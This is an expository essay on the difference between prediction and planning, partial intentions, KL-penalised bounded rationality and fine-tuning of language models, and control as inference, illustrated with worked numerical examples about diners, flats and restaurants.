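Yudkowsky argues that prediction and planning are different kinds of cognitive work. One of his tricks for getting out of bed is to picture himself getting up in a few moments and let that picture drive his muscles. He considers the picture a plan, even though it feels like a prediction, because its function is to control his body. He thinks human brains blur the two because evolution reused some predictive machinery for control, not because of any deep law. The chess computer Deep Blue kept prediction and planning separate, and it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

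Someone replying to him, apparently the essayist Anna Salamon, accepts this for an agent with only a few hypotheses and actions, but not for one with too many actions to consider one at a time. In the reply's example of the blog post, the blogger has to predict whether the post will contain X to work out whether to write for Alice. But when she decides whether to include X, she has to treat it as an open question. According to the reply, a person does this with many features, switching between planning each one from the inside and predicting it from the outside.

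Whether the blogger should write for Alice or Bob can depend on her forecasts about X. Suppose a post for Alice is worth 10 with X and 0 without it, while a post for Bob is worth 6 with X and 8 without it. With her forecasts, writing for Alice is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and writing for Bob is worth 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.8, so she should write for Alice. If she had no idea what she would do about X and put it at 50% for both readers, writing for Alice would be worth 5 and writing for Bob 7, so she would choose Bob.

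A defender of Yudkowsky can answer that she can plan further ahead instead of forecasting. The best post for Alice is worth 10 and the best post for Bob is worth 8, so she should choose Alice and include X. This works with four posts to compare, but with a million she has to use an estimate in place of the choices she hasn't examined. Even Deep Blue did this, because it could not search to the end of most games. It scored the positions where it stopped, and each score stood in for all later moves, including its own. But a score for a position is not a probability for each move, so the example still supports Yudkowsky's claim that a good planner need not mix the two.

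Planning for the best version can also be too optimistic, as in White's example of the Mother's Day call. If X requires a month of research and the blogger finishes such projects 30% of the time, a post for Alice is worth only 3 on average, and she should write for Bob. But if X takes five minutes and the only risk is that she forgets it, she can write for Alice and leave herself a note.

I think Yudkowsky is right that predictions and plans are different, because, as Hieronymi argued, different reasons bear on them. The reply is right that an agent with many options can't plan for long without predicting its own later choices, but that doesn't make predicting a choice the same as making it. Spohn and Levi could accept the arrangement too, because the blogger never needs a credence about a feature while she is deciding it.

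Another participant in the exchange points out that the blogger's prediction about X and her decision about the audience depend on each other. If she wrongly expects to leave X out, she will write for Bob and never discover that she would have included it for Alice.

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference paper, uses the same dependence of early choices on later ones to criticize Bratman. It attributes two claims to him: that forming an intention ends deliberation and comes before planning, and that it turns the agent's attention from ends to means. The paper opposes both with a model from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from the outcomes of their choices. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and it evaluates an action by simulating what would follow. The paper proposes that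 planning is this simulation. If so, deliberation is part of planning, and the agent chooses ends and means together.

The paper's evidence comes from experiments in which people make choices in two stages. Suppose going left leads to room one 70% of the time and room two 30% of the time, while going right reverses those odds. If the best prize in room one is 10 and the best in room two is 4, left is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 and right is worth 5.8. If the prize in room one drops to 2, left is worth 2.6 and right 3.4, so a person who simulates both stages will switch to right. The paper reports that in tasks of this kind, first choices often reflect both the later prizes and the odds of reaching them.

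This is good evidence that people think about means while they are still choosing ends, but weaker evidence against lasting intentions. To test whether intentions last, an experimenter could let someone choose left and then, on the way, make right very slightly better. Someone who only simulates would turn back if turning back were free. On Bratman's account she would usually carry on, because such a small difference wouldn't get past the filter. The paper also allows simulation at different levels of detail. An agent can treat "get a drink" as one choice, although it groups many small choices about the angle of the arm. I think an agent that has chosen the drink but not yet the angles has a partial plan.

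### Intending what one may not do

A plan can also be tentative as a whole. In *Uncertainty and Intention*, Lennertz (2023) considers someone whose roommate tells her they are out of eggs. On a free Sunday she says, "I will go to the store today," which seems to express an intention, a belief that she will go, and a commitment to going. On a busy Friday she says, "I will probably go to the store today." This still seems to express some kind of intention, but Lennertz argues that this intention can't come with both the belief and the commitment. Either she has an ordinary intention to go but doesn't believe outright that she will, or she has a partial intention that doesn't commit her to going.

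He distinguishes this from mere prediction with two other speakers who could say the same words. A habitual sleepwalker about to take a nap may say that she will probably go to the store, because that is where she usually ends up. Someone else thinks that going would be a bad idea, but expects to have a few drinks later and then want a party-size bag of snacks. All three speakers may be 70% confident that they will go. But if the Friday speaker knows that she needs her car to get there, lending it to a friend for the whole day would be a mistake. It would not be a mistake for the person who expects to be drunk, because she doesn't yet intend to go.

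Sometimes a speaker says "probably" because her plan depends on a condition. In a variant of the example, she can't get to the store before 8:15 p.m. and isn't sure it stays open until nine. Lennertz suggests that she intends to go if it is open. Like the robot with the widget, she has decided what to do in each case and is waiting to find out which one holds.

Richard Holton defended partial intentions in *Partial Belief, Partial Intention* (2008). Suppose a man has overdue library books. He plans to return them, and he also plans to renew them online. He can't do both, because he can't renew a book that he has returned. Intending two things that exclude each other breaks an ordinary rule of consistency, yet he seems quite sensible. If there is a 60% chance that the library is open and an independent 70% chance that the website works, his chance of avoiding a fine is 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 88%,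 which is better than either plan offers alone. Holton argues that the man partly intends each, as one of several routes to the same end. The drawback of keeping both routes open is that he has to carry the books and his laptop.

These cases may not need a new kind of intention. We could say that the man fully intends to avoid the fine, to return the books if the library is open, and to renew them if it isn't. In *Degrees of Intention*, McGinn describes the stubborn intuition behind this doubt: decisions seem to be all or nothing, and it is hard to imagine deciding only weakly to go swimming. I find the conditional description adequate for the library books, but it is less natural for the Friday speaker if she can't name the condition her trip depends on. She may just have a crowded day in which many small things could get in the way. In either description, the degree of intention is not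 a probability. The man may put equal effort into both plans and still expect to use the website.

Bratman held that a person can intend something without believing that she will succeed. In *Velleman on Intention*, Holton (2009) raises the problem that, on this view, it is unclear how intentions help people coordinate. For example, if the Friday speaker isn't sure that she will go, her roommate doesn't know whether to buy eggs.

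### When to leave a choice open

Suppose the woman is planning a dinner with a friend. A restaurant with a garden would be worth 10 to her in sunshine and 2 in rain, and an indoor restaurant would be worth 7 in any weather. There is a 50% chance of rain. If she chooses now, the garden is worth 6 on average, so she should choose indoors and get 7. If she waits until she can see the sky, she gets 10 half the time and 7 half the time, or 8.5 on average. Leaving the choice open is therefore worth 1.5 to her, but it would be worth nothing if she were going to learn nothing more about the weather before dinner.

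Now suppose her friend is travelling from out of town and must set off for one of the restaurants before either of them knows the weather. If they go to different places, the evening is worth nothing. If the woman leaves the choice open and her friend picks a restaurant at random, they meet half the time, and the evening is worth 0.5 × 8.5 = 4.25. Settling on the indoor restaurant is worth 7, so leaving the choice open, which previously gained her 1.5, now loses her 2.75.

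The loss comes from the friend's uncertainty, and the woman can leave her choice open without necessarily causing that uncertainty. If the friend can also see the sky before choosing where to go, they can agree on "the garden if it's sunny, otherwise indoors" and get the full 8.5. Leaving a choice open therefore causes a loss when other people must act before they can observe what the choice depends on.

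A person can stand in the same relation to her future self. One participant in the Yudkowsky exchange describes a programming project that could be ambitious or modest. The ambitious version requires redesigning the data structures right away, while the modest one needs only small changes to the existing code. Leaving the choice open has a drawback, because the programmer has to start somewhere, and she may learn how ambitious to be from the early work itself. A commenter on Salamon's essay *Believing In* suggests that coordinating with one's future self takes the same resource as coordinating with other people who resemble oneself.

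This is also a reason for limited creatures to settle some things outright. Holton (2014), in *Intention as a Model for Belief*, argues that people need stable, all-out states to make planning and coordination manageable. He extends the point from intentions to beliefs, and he doubts that people have anything like credences as philosophers usually understand them. If he is right, the credence reading describes an idealised agent better than it describes the woman. But one can accept his point about planning without sharing that doubt. She may be 95% confident that her friend will come and simply book a table for two, since a plan that allowed for the other 5% at every later step would soon have too many branches to follow.

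### Partial plans, indecision and chance

One diner will let the weather determine where she eats on Friday, another can't decide, and a third has resolved to toss a coin. An observer might give 50/50 odds on the garden for all three. As with the job offer, only the undecided diner could remove the uncertainty by thinking more. The coin-tosser has left nothing open in her plan, because she has settled on a method and lacks only the result.

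Partial plans often leave things open with no condition attached. The diner who is waiting for the weather may not have thought about the wine, because she has no reason to choose it before Friday. This differs from indecision because she isn't trying to choose yet and has already settled enough to act on. She can book a babysitter, refuse another invitation for that evening and tell her friend which train to catch. The undecided diner could do all this too if only the restaurant were unsettled. If she is also torn about whether to have dinner at all, she can't yet use the dinner to rule anything out.

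## How far should the distribution narrow when thinking is costly?

The undecided diner could settle where to eat by thinking for longer, but that would take time she could use for something else. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) gives the example of an antelope choosing which way to flee from a predator. If it compared every route, the predator would probably eat it before it found the best one. *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments* (Ortega, 2010) starts from a similar puzzle. No computer can run AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, yet ants find their way across difficult ground with very little computing power.

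Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that agents with limited resources look for an option that is good enough and then stop. Ortega and Braun's theory of information-theoretic bounded rationality gives a formula for how far an action distribution should move before the agent acts.

### The trade-off and its solution

The theory uses the policy reading. The starting distribution, p₀, gives the probability of each action if the agent acts without planning, perhaps out of habit. Planning turns p₀ into a final distribution, p. The agent gains if p has a higher expected utility, but it pays more the further p is from p₀. The best p maximises

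Σ p(a) U(a) − (1/b) Σ p(a) ln (p(a) / p₀(a))

Here U(a) is the utility of action a. The second sum is the KL divergence of p from p₀, in natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits. The number b is the exchange rate between information and utility, and a high b means that deliberation subtracts little utility.

Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm from three assumptions about the effort needed to narrow a set of possibilities. The effort depends only on the probability of the smaller set given the larger one, it increases as that probability falls, and narrowing in two steps takes as much total effort as narrowing all at once. Suppose someone starts with eight equally likely letters and halves the number three times. Each halving has a probability of 1/2, so each takes the same effort, and all three together take three times as much as one. Because the probabilities of successive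 steps multiply while the effort adds, the effort must depend on the logarithm of the probability.

The solution multiplies each action's starting probability by exp(bU(a)) and then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

p\*(a) = p₀(a) exp(bU(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(a) exp(bU(a))

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof, which runs as follows in the present notation.

1. Take the logarithm of the solution and rearrange it to get U(a) = (1/b) ln (p\*(a) / p₀(a)) + (1/b) ln Z.
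2. Put this expression for U(a) into the quantity that the best p maximises. The p₀ terms cancel and leave (1/b) ln Z − (1/b) Σ p(a) ln (p(a) / p\*(a)).
3. The term with ln Z is the same whatever p is. The remaining sum is the KL divergence of p from p\*, which is zero if they are equal and positive otherwise.
4. The quantity is therefore highest when p = p\*.

If one action is better than another by one unit of utility, planning multiplies the odds in its favour by e^b. This factor is about 2.7 when b = 1 and about 20 when b = 3. When b = 0, the factor is 1, so the agent does no planning and acts on its starting distribution. As b grows without bound, the probability of the best action approaches 1. If several actions tie for best, they share the probability in their starting proportions.

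Suppose the woman moving for her new job has found three flats, worth 2, 1 and 0 to her, and would be equally likely to rent any of them without planning. At b = 1 the multipliers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

| b | Best flat | Middle flat | Worst flat | Entropy (bits) | Expected utility | Cost of planning | Utility minus cost |
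|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 1.58 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.30 | 1.95 | 0.30 | 1.65 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

At b = 1, planning until she was certain of the best flat would subtract 1.10 from her utility and leave her with 0.90, less than she gets with no planning. At b = 3, removing the last 5% of doubt would add 0.05 to her expected utility, but the extra planning would subtract 0.07. When b is finite, it is always better to keep some doubt, because removing the last of it subtracts more utility than it adds. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves for the same formula that every action that starts with a nonzero probability ends with one.

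The cost depends on how far the distribution moves, which equals how much it narrows only if the starting probabilities are equal. Suppose the woman has a strong habit of renting places like the middle flat, so she starts with 90% on it and 5% on each of the others. The entropy is then 0.57 bits. It rises to 0.68 bits at b = 1 and to 1.01 bits at b = 3, where she is almost evenly split between her habit and the best flat. It falls again at higher values, reaching 0.25 bits at b = 6. So someone with a bad habit may become less predictable when she starts to think, and become predictable again only if she thinks much more.

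### Sampling from the result or taking its peak

At b = 1, the woman gets 1.58 on average if she samples from her final distribution, but she would get 2 every time if she took the most probable flat. It seems perverse to plan, give one flat 67% of the probability, and then rent another a third of the time.

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) nevertheless hold, in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, that the optimal agent draws one random sample from its distribution, and that always choosing the most probable action would exceed the limit on its information. Always renting the best flat is itself a policy, and it lies 1.10 units from her starting distribution. The best trade-off at b = 1 moves her only 0.27 units, so always renting that flat would require more planning than she has done.

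This is easier to accept once we see how she can sample from the distribution without ever calculating it. Ortega and colleagues describe a method called rejection sampling:

1. She picks a flat at random from her starting distribution and inspects it.
2. She accepts it with probability exp(b(U − 2)), where U is its utility and 2 is the most that any flat could be worth. At b = 1, she always accepts the best flat, and accepts the middle one 37% of the time and the worst 14% of the time.
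3. If she rejects it, she picks again, and she rents the first flat that she accepts.

Over many such searches, she rents the three flats 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. She needs 2 inspections on average at b = 1 and 2.9 at b = 3. If there were a million flats, a third of each kind, these averages would stay the same, while comparing every flat would take a million inspections. However, she must know how good the best flat could be before she finds it. If she guesses 3 instead of 2, she still gets the right distribution, but her search takes 2.7 times as long.

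A woman who searches in this way ends up with one flat and never sees the figures 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. To find the most probable flat, she would have to repeat the search many times and count the results, which is more planning. Ortega and colleagues are therefore right about an agent whose distribution only summarises where its search might end. On the search reading, the case is different for a planner that has already computed a weight for each flat and can read all three. Sampling would lose it 0.42 on average and save no work, so it should take the most probable flat unless it has a separate reason to vary its choice, such as exploring or being unpredictable to an opponent.

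### Does the formula measure the cost of thinking?

KL divergence need not match how much computation a decision takes. Suppose a prize is in the left-hand box if the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and in the right-hand box otherwise. A second prize is hidden in the same way, according to whether 17 × 3 is even. Going from 50/50 to certainty about which box to open is a change of 1 bit in either case, but only the first problem takes more than a moment to solve. Someone could also spend an evening comparing two flats and end up with the same odds of choosing each as before. The KL divergence would then be zero, even though she spent the whole evening thinking.

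Ortega and Braun leave it to future work to relate their cost to the time and memory that algorithms use. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) treats this abstraction as an advantage, because a modeller can assume that thinking has limits without speculating about their source. It also cites a remark by the economist Christopher Sims that this may not satisfy a psychologist, who wants to know where the costs come from.

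The theory's measure of effort is more plausible when a search has no structure to exploit. Ortega and colleagues use the example of looking for the longest straw in a huge, disordered heap, where the best method is to pull out straws until one is long enough. If one straw in 8 is long enough, the search takes 8 draws on average, and the formula gives 3 bits. If one in 1,000 is long enough, it takes 1,000 draws on average, and the formula gives about 10 bits. The second search takes 125 times as many draws, but only a little more than three times as many bits. If every draw takes a minute, the formula ranks the searches correctly but greatly understates the difference between them.

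Ortega and Braun also consider an agent for which each draw has a direct cost. It draws numbered balls from an urn, puts each one back, and keeps track of the highest number. Each extra draw is expected to help less than the one before, so the agent should stop when the expected gain from another draw falls below its cost. In their example, with numbers from 1 to 10 and a cost of 0.02 per draw, the agent does best to stop after about 35 draws.

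The number of draws plays much the same role as b. If the woman inspected three flats at random, possibly seeing the same one more than once, and rented the best of them, her probabilities would be 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04, close to the result for b = 1. Ortega and Braun prove that the two kinds of distribution converge as the number of draws and b increase together. This is weaker support than it sounds, because both distributions approach certainty about the same action. The formula is safest to treat as what Gottwald and Braun call an "as if" model, which can fit an agent's choices without describing its computations.

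The other common objection is that choosing b takes thought too. Suppose an agent subtracts a penalty for the effort of evaluating each plan from that plan's utility, then looks for the highest result. Ortega and colleagues point out that this is another problem of perfect optimisation, usually harder than the original. Solving it also takes effort, which the agent would have to account for in a further optimisation problem, and so on without end.

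They answer that the agent keeps improving its provisional answer until something interrupts it, and then acts on what it has, without reasoning about its limits. An observer who sees how its choices vary can describe them as a trade-off with a certain b, although the agent never made that trade-off. Gottwald and Braun likewise derive b from a constraint. If the woman has to average 1.58 from her choice of flat and moves no further from her habits than she must, b is 1.

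This stops the regress, but if b only reflects when the agent ran out of time, the formula gives the best distribution for an agent that stops then. It doesn't show whether the agent should have stopped then. The antelope may have a good value of b because evolution removed antelopes that deliberated too long. A woman looking for a flat can allow herself two weekends because that was enough last time. Neither has solved a harder optimisation problem to set the limit, and it may not suit the present case.

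### Policy compression in people

If people balance reward against the amount of information they must use to get it, they should fall back on their usual actions when memory or time is short. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, tested this with 200 participants online. On each trial, participants saw one of three pictures and pressed one of three keys, usually within two seconds. They learned by trial and error which key was most likely to earn a reward for each picture.

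In Lai and Gershman's model, the starting distribution is how often the participant presses each key overall. She pays a cost to the extent that her probabilities for a particular picture differ from those overall frequencies. The average KL divergence between them is called policy complexity. It is zero for someone who ignores the pictures, and log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits for someone who presses a different key for each of three equally common pictures. "Policy compression" means giving up some of this complexity, and the formula is the same as before:

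π(a | s) ∝ P(a) exp(bQ(s, a))

Here, s is the picture, P(a) is the overall frequency of key a, and Q(s, a) is the average reward for pressing it when the participant sees s.

In one task, one picture made up 60% of the trials and the other two 20% each. For a rare picture, two of the keys were equally bad, but participants pressed the one that was right for the common picture more often than the other. The effects were small, at 0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations for the two rare pictures. When all the pictures were equally common, this preference disappeared.

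In another task, two of the three pictures each had two keys that were always rewarded, and one of those keys was also rewarded for the third picture. Participants favoured this shared key by 0.31 and 0.34 standard deviations, although reward alone gave them no reason to. They also earned more reward, with less complex policies, than when each picture had its own key.

In the last task, Lai and Gershman cut the time limit from two seconds to one. Policy complexity fell by 0.50 standard deviations, rewards fell by 0.49, and choices became more random. When participants saw the third picture, they more often wrongly pressed the key that was right for the other two, but their mistakes on those two didn't reliably change.

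The lopsided mistakes are the best evidence here, because a standard learning model with the same randomness, and another with a separate working memory, both predict that people will press equally good keys equally often. The drop in reward under time pressure is weaker evidence, because those models have no mechanism for a time limit and most theories with one would predict the drop. The results also don't show that the cost is specifically KL divergence, since a participant who followed the rule "if in doubt, press the usual key" would show a similar bias. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* extends the idea to larger sets of actions, where it predicts that people with less time will also use fewer different actions.

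### Fine-tuning a language model on reward

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it defines a probability distribution over whole texts. On the policy reading, this is its action distribution. Developers often fine-tune a trained model by having it generate texts, scoring them with a reward, and making high-scoring texts more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from a second model trained to predict which texts people prefer.

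Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a model trained only to maximise its average reward should end up always producing the highest-scoring text. A better reward would not prevent this, and nobody would want a model that could write only one story, even if that story were the best. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the KL divergence from the original model. This is Ortega and Braun's trade-off with β = 1/b, and Korbak and colleagues show that it has the same solution, the original probability of each text multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled. With β = 1, three equally likely replies with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 would end up with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

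The mathematics is the same, but the reason for the penalty differs. For the antelope, it represents the effort of thinking. In fine-tuning, it protects the fluency and variety the model has already learned, and developers would want it even with unlimited computing power. Korbak and colleagues describe the result as a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence. They argue that the method works because it brings the model close to a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. They point out that maximising reward alone leads to collapse, while methods that only match a target succeed.

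Fine-tuned models have much narrower output distributions than the originals. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) compared original and fine-tuned versions of Meta's older Llama-2 and Llama-3 models on tasks such as exam questions, news and stories. It measured the branching factor, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens. An entropy of 1 bit per token gives a branching factor of 2. Fine-tuning cut the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and in the most extreme case from 12 to 1.2 at the start of the output. Even a factor of 2 is a lot, because halving the choices at each of 20 tokens divides the effective number of outputs by about a million.

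Some of this narrowing comes from the examples of instructions and answers that the fine-tuned models also learned from, rather than from reward. Yang and colleagues found that a model that has not been fine-tuned also narrows sharply if its output begins with a few words in the style of a fine-tuned one, such as "Sure". They suggest that fine-tuning mostly steers a model towards narrow continuations that it already had. That fits the reweighting formula, which can raise or lower a text's probability but cannot raise it from zero.

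In theory, the KL penalty prevents complete collapse because every text keeps some probability, but that probability can be negligible. With b = 10, the reply worth 0 would have a probability of about two in a billion. Training may also miss the theoretical optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers tasks in which every answer is either right or wrong, and models that cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly. Suppose a varied version of a model is right 98% of the time and has a KL divergence of 1 from the original, while a narrower version is right 99% of the time and has a divergence of 4. With β = 0.01, the varied version scores higher, 0.97 to 0.95. With β = 0.001, the narrower version scores higher, 0.986 to 0.979. A small enough β makes any gain in accuracy outweigh any loss of variety.

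The direction in which developers measure the divergence also matters. If the original model uses two methods of solving a problem equally often and the new one uses them 99% and 1% of the time, the divergence that developers usually penalise is 0.92 bits. Measured the other way round, from the new model to the original, it is 2.33 bits. The usual penalty is therefore relatively small for a model that drops one of its methods. *ARMOR* (2026) measured both directions during training and found that raising β greatly reduced the penalised divergence, while the other fell much more slowly. The models lost some of the original's ways of reasoning even though they stayed close to it by the usual measure.

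*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself narrows the distribution, and that the penalty only limits this narrowing. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that the model produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Replies with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 would then have probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0 without any penalty.

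Developers who keep the penalty have to choose β, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their theory offers little help with this. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that variety declines continuously without a penalty, and that a penalty preserves some of it but lowers training accuracy. It finds this tradeoff worthwhile when the original model is already capable, but staying close to the start can prevent a weak model from learning. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), which trained models on mathematics, a larger penalty delayed the collapse but substantially lowered accuracy. A cruder option, which resembles the interrupted agent, is to stop training once the model has moved a set distance from where it began. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), the result often differs little from using a penalty.

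## How does control as inference turn choice into conditioning?

The exponential formula can also be derived without assuming a penalty on thinking. In control as inference, it follows from working out what the agent probably did, supposing that things went well.

People often infer past actions from their outcomes. If a friend took the bus to dinner and arrived on time, and only two buses would have got her there by then, she must have caught one of those two. A planner makes the same kind of inference about the future. She supposes she has arrived on time, infers which bus she caught, and catches it. Toussaint's *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior* compares this with perception. Inference methods usually compute a distribution over states of the world given observations, but they can also compute one over actions.

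Suppose the woman with the new job has eight equally likely routes to work, and three of them get her there by nine. Conditioning on her arriving by nine removes the other five routes and gives each of these three a probability of 1/3. Her uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 1.58, but the calculation does not select one of the three. *Planning by Probabilistic Inference* (Attias, 2003) uses this approach. It gives each action a starting probability, then computes the posterior, which is the distribution conditioned on the agent reaching its goal within a set number of steps.

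Khardon and Sanner (2017), in *Stochastic Planning and Lifted Inference*, use Bayes' rule to explain why this finds good plans. For a plan A and a goal G,

P(A | G) = P(G | A) P(A) / P(G)

If every plan has the same starting probability P(A), then the plan most likely to reach the goal is also the most probable plan given that the agent reached it.

### Making success a matter of degree

An agent either reaches a goal or doesn't, but most outcomes are better or worse by degrees. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, handles degrees with an artificial event called an optimality variable. This tutorial is a key reference for the field, according to *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020). When every action has a certain outcome, the model has three parts:

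1. At each time t, the agent is in a state s and takes an action a, which leads to one known next state.
2. In each state there is a starting distribution over actions. Levine makes it uniform for simplicity.
3. At each time there is an optimality variable O, which is either 1 ("this step was optimal") or 0. Its probability depends on the reward r: P(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a)).

Since a probability can't be more than 1, the rewards in this definition must be zero or negative. Subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward ensures this.

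The planner now supposes that O = 1 at every step. The probability of this for a whole trajectory τ, meaning a sequence of states and actions, is the product of the exponentials for its steps. A product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum, so Bayes' rule gives

P(τ | O = 1 at every step) ∝ P₀(τ) exp(total reward of τ)

where P₀(τ) is the product of the starting probabilities of the actions in τ. If all trajectories start out equally likely, the one with the highest total reward becomes the most probable.

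Suppose the woman is looking for dinner and comes to a fork in the road. The left road leads to two restaurants, worth 2 and 0 to her. The right road leads to two worth 1.5 each. She knows all of this, and each of the four paths starts with a probability of 1/4.

| Path | Reward | Reward minus 2 | Probability that O = 1 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, good restaurant | 2 | 0 | 1 | 42.6% |
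| Left, bad restaurant | 0 | −2 | 0.14 | 5.8% |
| Right, first restaurant | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.61 | 25.8% |
| Right, second restaurant | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.61 | 25.8% |

The most probable path goes left, but the more probable first turn is right, at 52%, because the two paths on the right are together more likely than the two on the left.

So "what did she probably do?" has two answers here. In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues sort earlier methods by which answer they look for. They class Attias's method as a search for the single most probable sequence of actions, and list Levine's tutorial under both that type and the type that adds up probabilities. The two answers lead to different results at the fork, where the woman gets 2 if she follows the most probable path, but 1.5 if she takes the more probable turn and then picks a restaurant.

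### Working backwards from the end

One can list four paths by hand, but 20 steps with 10 possible actions at each step give 10²⁰ paths. Levine avoids listing them by computing what he calls backward messages. The message β(s, a) is the probability that all steps from now on will be optimal if the agent takes action a in state s, and β(s) is the same probability before the agent has picked an action.

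1. At the last step, β(s, a) is exp(r(s, a)).
2. The message for a state, β(s), is the average of the messages for its actions, weighted by their starting probabilities.
3. One step earlier, β(s, a) is exp(r(s, a)) times the message for the state that the action leads to.
4. When the messages reach the present, the probability of each action is its starting probability times β(s, a)/β(s).

If the 10²⁰ paths run through only 100 different states, this takes at most 20 × 100 × 10 = 20,000 messages for actions.

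At the fork, the message for turning left is the average of 1 and 0.135, or 0.568, and the message for turning right is 0.607. The average of these two messages is 0.587, so the probability of turning right is 0.5 × 0.607/0.587, which is 52% again.

Levine then takes logarithms, writing Q(s, a) for the logarithm of β(s, a) and V(s) for the logarithm of β(s). He leaves out the uniform starting probabilities, which gives

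V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(next state)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

An ordinary planner uses the second equation too, but it sets V(s) to the highest Q(s, a). Levine calls his version of V a soft value because it behaves like a softened maximum. If one action is far better than the rest, the soft value is close to the value of that action. If several actions are about equally good, the soft value is higher than the value of any of them. In the original units, the ordinary values of left and right are 2 and 1.5. The soft values are ln(e² + e⁰) = 2.13 and ln(2e^1.5) = 2.19. The second restaurant on the right adds 0.69 to the soft value of going right, while the bad restaurant on the left adds only 0.13 to that of going left.

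We can safely leave out the starting probabilities only if every state offers the same number of actions. Suppose a third restaurant opens on the left and is also worth 0. The formula with the sum now gives left a probability of 51%, so adding a restaurant that nobody would want has made the street more attractive. If we average instead, as in the messages, right gets 59%. Summing amounts to giving the five complete paths equal starting probabilities, while averaging gives equal starting probabilities to the options at each junction.

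Even averaging depends on how the woman counts the options. If the good restaurant on the left had two doors and she counted each as an option, the probability of going left would be 54% with the average and 64% with the sum. A second door would not affect a planner that takes the maximum.

### Reward plus entropy

The posterior also maximises expected reward minus the KL divergence from the starting distribution. This is the earlier trade-off with b = 1, applied to whole trajectories instead of single actions. If all trajectories start out equally likely, the divergence is a constant minus the entropy, so the posterior maximises expected reward plus entropy. Levine shows that when outcomes are certain, some policy matches the posterior exactly, and that policy maximises expected reward plus entropy.

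Levine calls this maximum-entropy control. At the fork, always walking to the best restaurant has a reward of 2 and an entropy of 0, for a total of 2. The posterior has an average reward of 1.63 and an entropy of 1.23, for a total of 2.85.

This total includes the entropy of later choices, which is why the agent favours the right at the fork. Levine contrasts the method with an older one, Boltzmann exploration, which first computes the ordinary values of the actions and then chooses each with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. With values of 2 for left and 1.5 for right, it would turn left 62% of the time. A maximum-entropy agent also seeks out states where it will be able to vary its choice.

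The size of the rewards determines how much this matters. In the table, all the rewards are multiplied by the same number before conditioning, and the average reward is given in the original units.

| Rewards multiplied by | Left | Right | Average reward | Uncertainty about the path (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.25 | 2 |
| 1 | 48% | 52% | 1.63 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 69% | 31% | 1.84 | 1.22 |
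| 10 | 99% | 1% | 1.99 | 0.12 |

The multiplier plays the same role as b did for the costly thinker. Left becomes more likely than right at a multiplier of about 1.22. In ordinary decision theory, by contrast, tripling every utility doesn't change which action is best. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) defends the dependence on scale for a similar model by treating the size of a reward as meaningful. On that interpretation, a small difference in reward expresses a weak preference, so the agent's behaviour should be more varied. This defence doesn't apply when a designer picks the units for convenience, because that choice can then determine which way the agent turns.

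### Is it worth keeping options open?

The formula adds 0.69 for the second restaurant on the right, although that restaurant is of no use to the woman. She will eat only one dinner, and she will learn nothing more before choosing where, so turning right to keep her options open gains her nothing. An open choice was useful when she was choosing between the garden and the indoor restaurant, because she would see the sky before deciding.

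The chance that she will choose badly later doesn't justify her preference for turning right. If she picked a restaurant at random once she was in the street, left would be worth 1 on average and right 1.5. Right is better as long as she would choose the good restaurant on the left less than 75% of the time. But under her own maximum-entropy policy she would choose it 88% of the time, which makes left worth 1.76.

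Choosing right would also make sense if each street had a more than 50% chance of having one restaurant closed, with either restaurant equally likely to be the closed one. The entropy term can stand in for risks like these that the model leaves out, but it adds the same amount whether or not the risks are real.

The entropy bonus can make an agent choose the worse option when success depends on precision. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) presents a problem in which one turn leads to a place where a tenth of the possible actions earn 1 and the rest earn −20. The other turn leads to a place where every action earns −1. An agent that can pick its actions precisely should take the first turn, but the second has a higher soft value because it offers a wide choice of poor actions rather than a narrow band of good ones.

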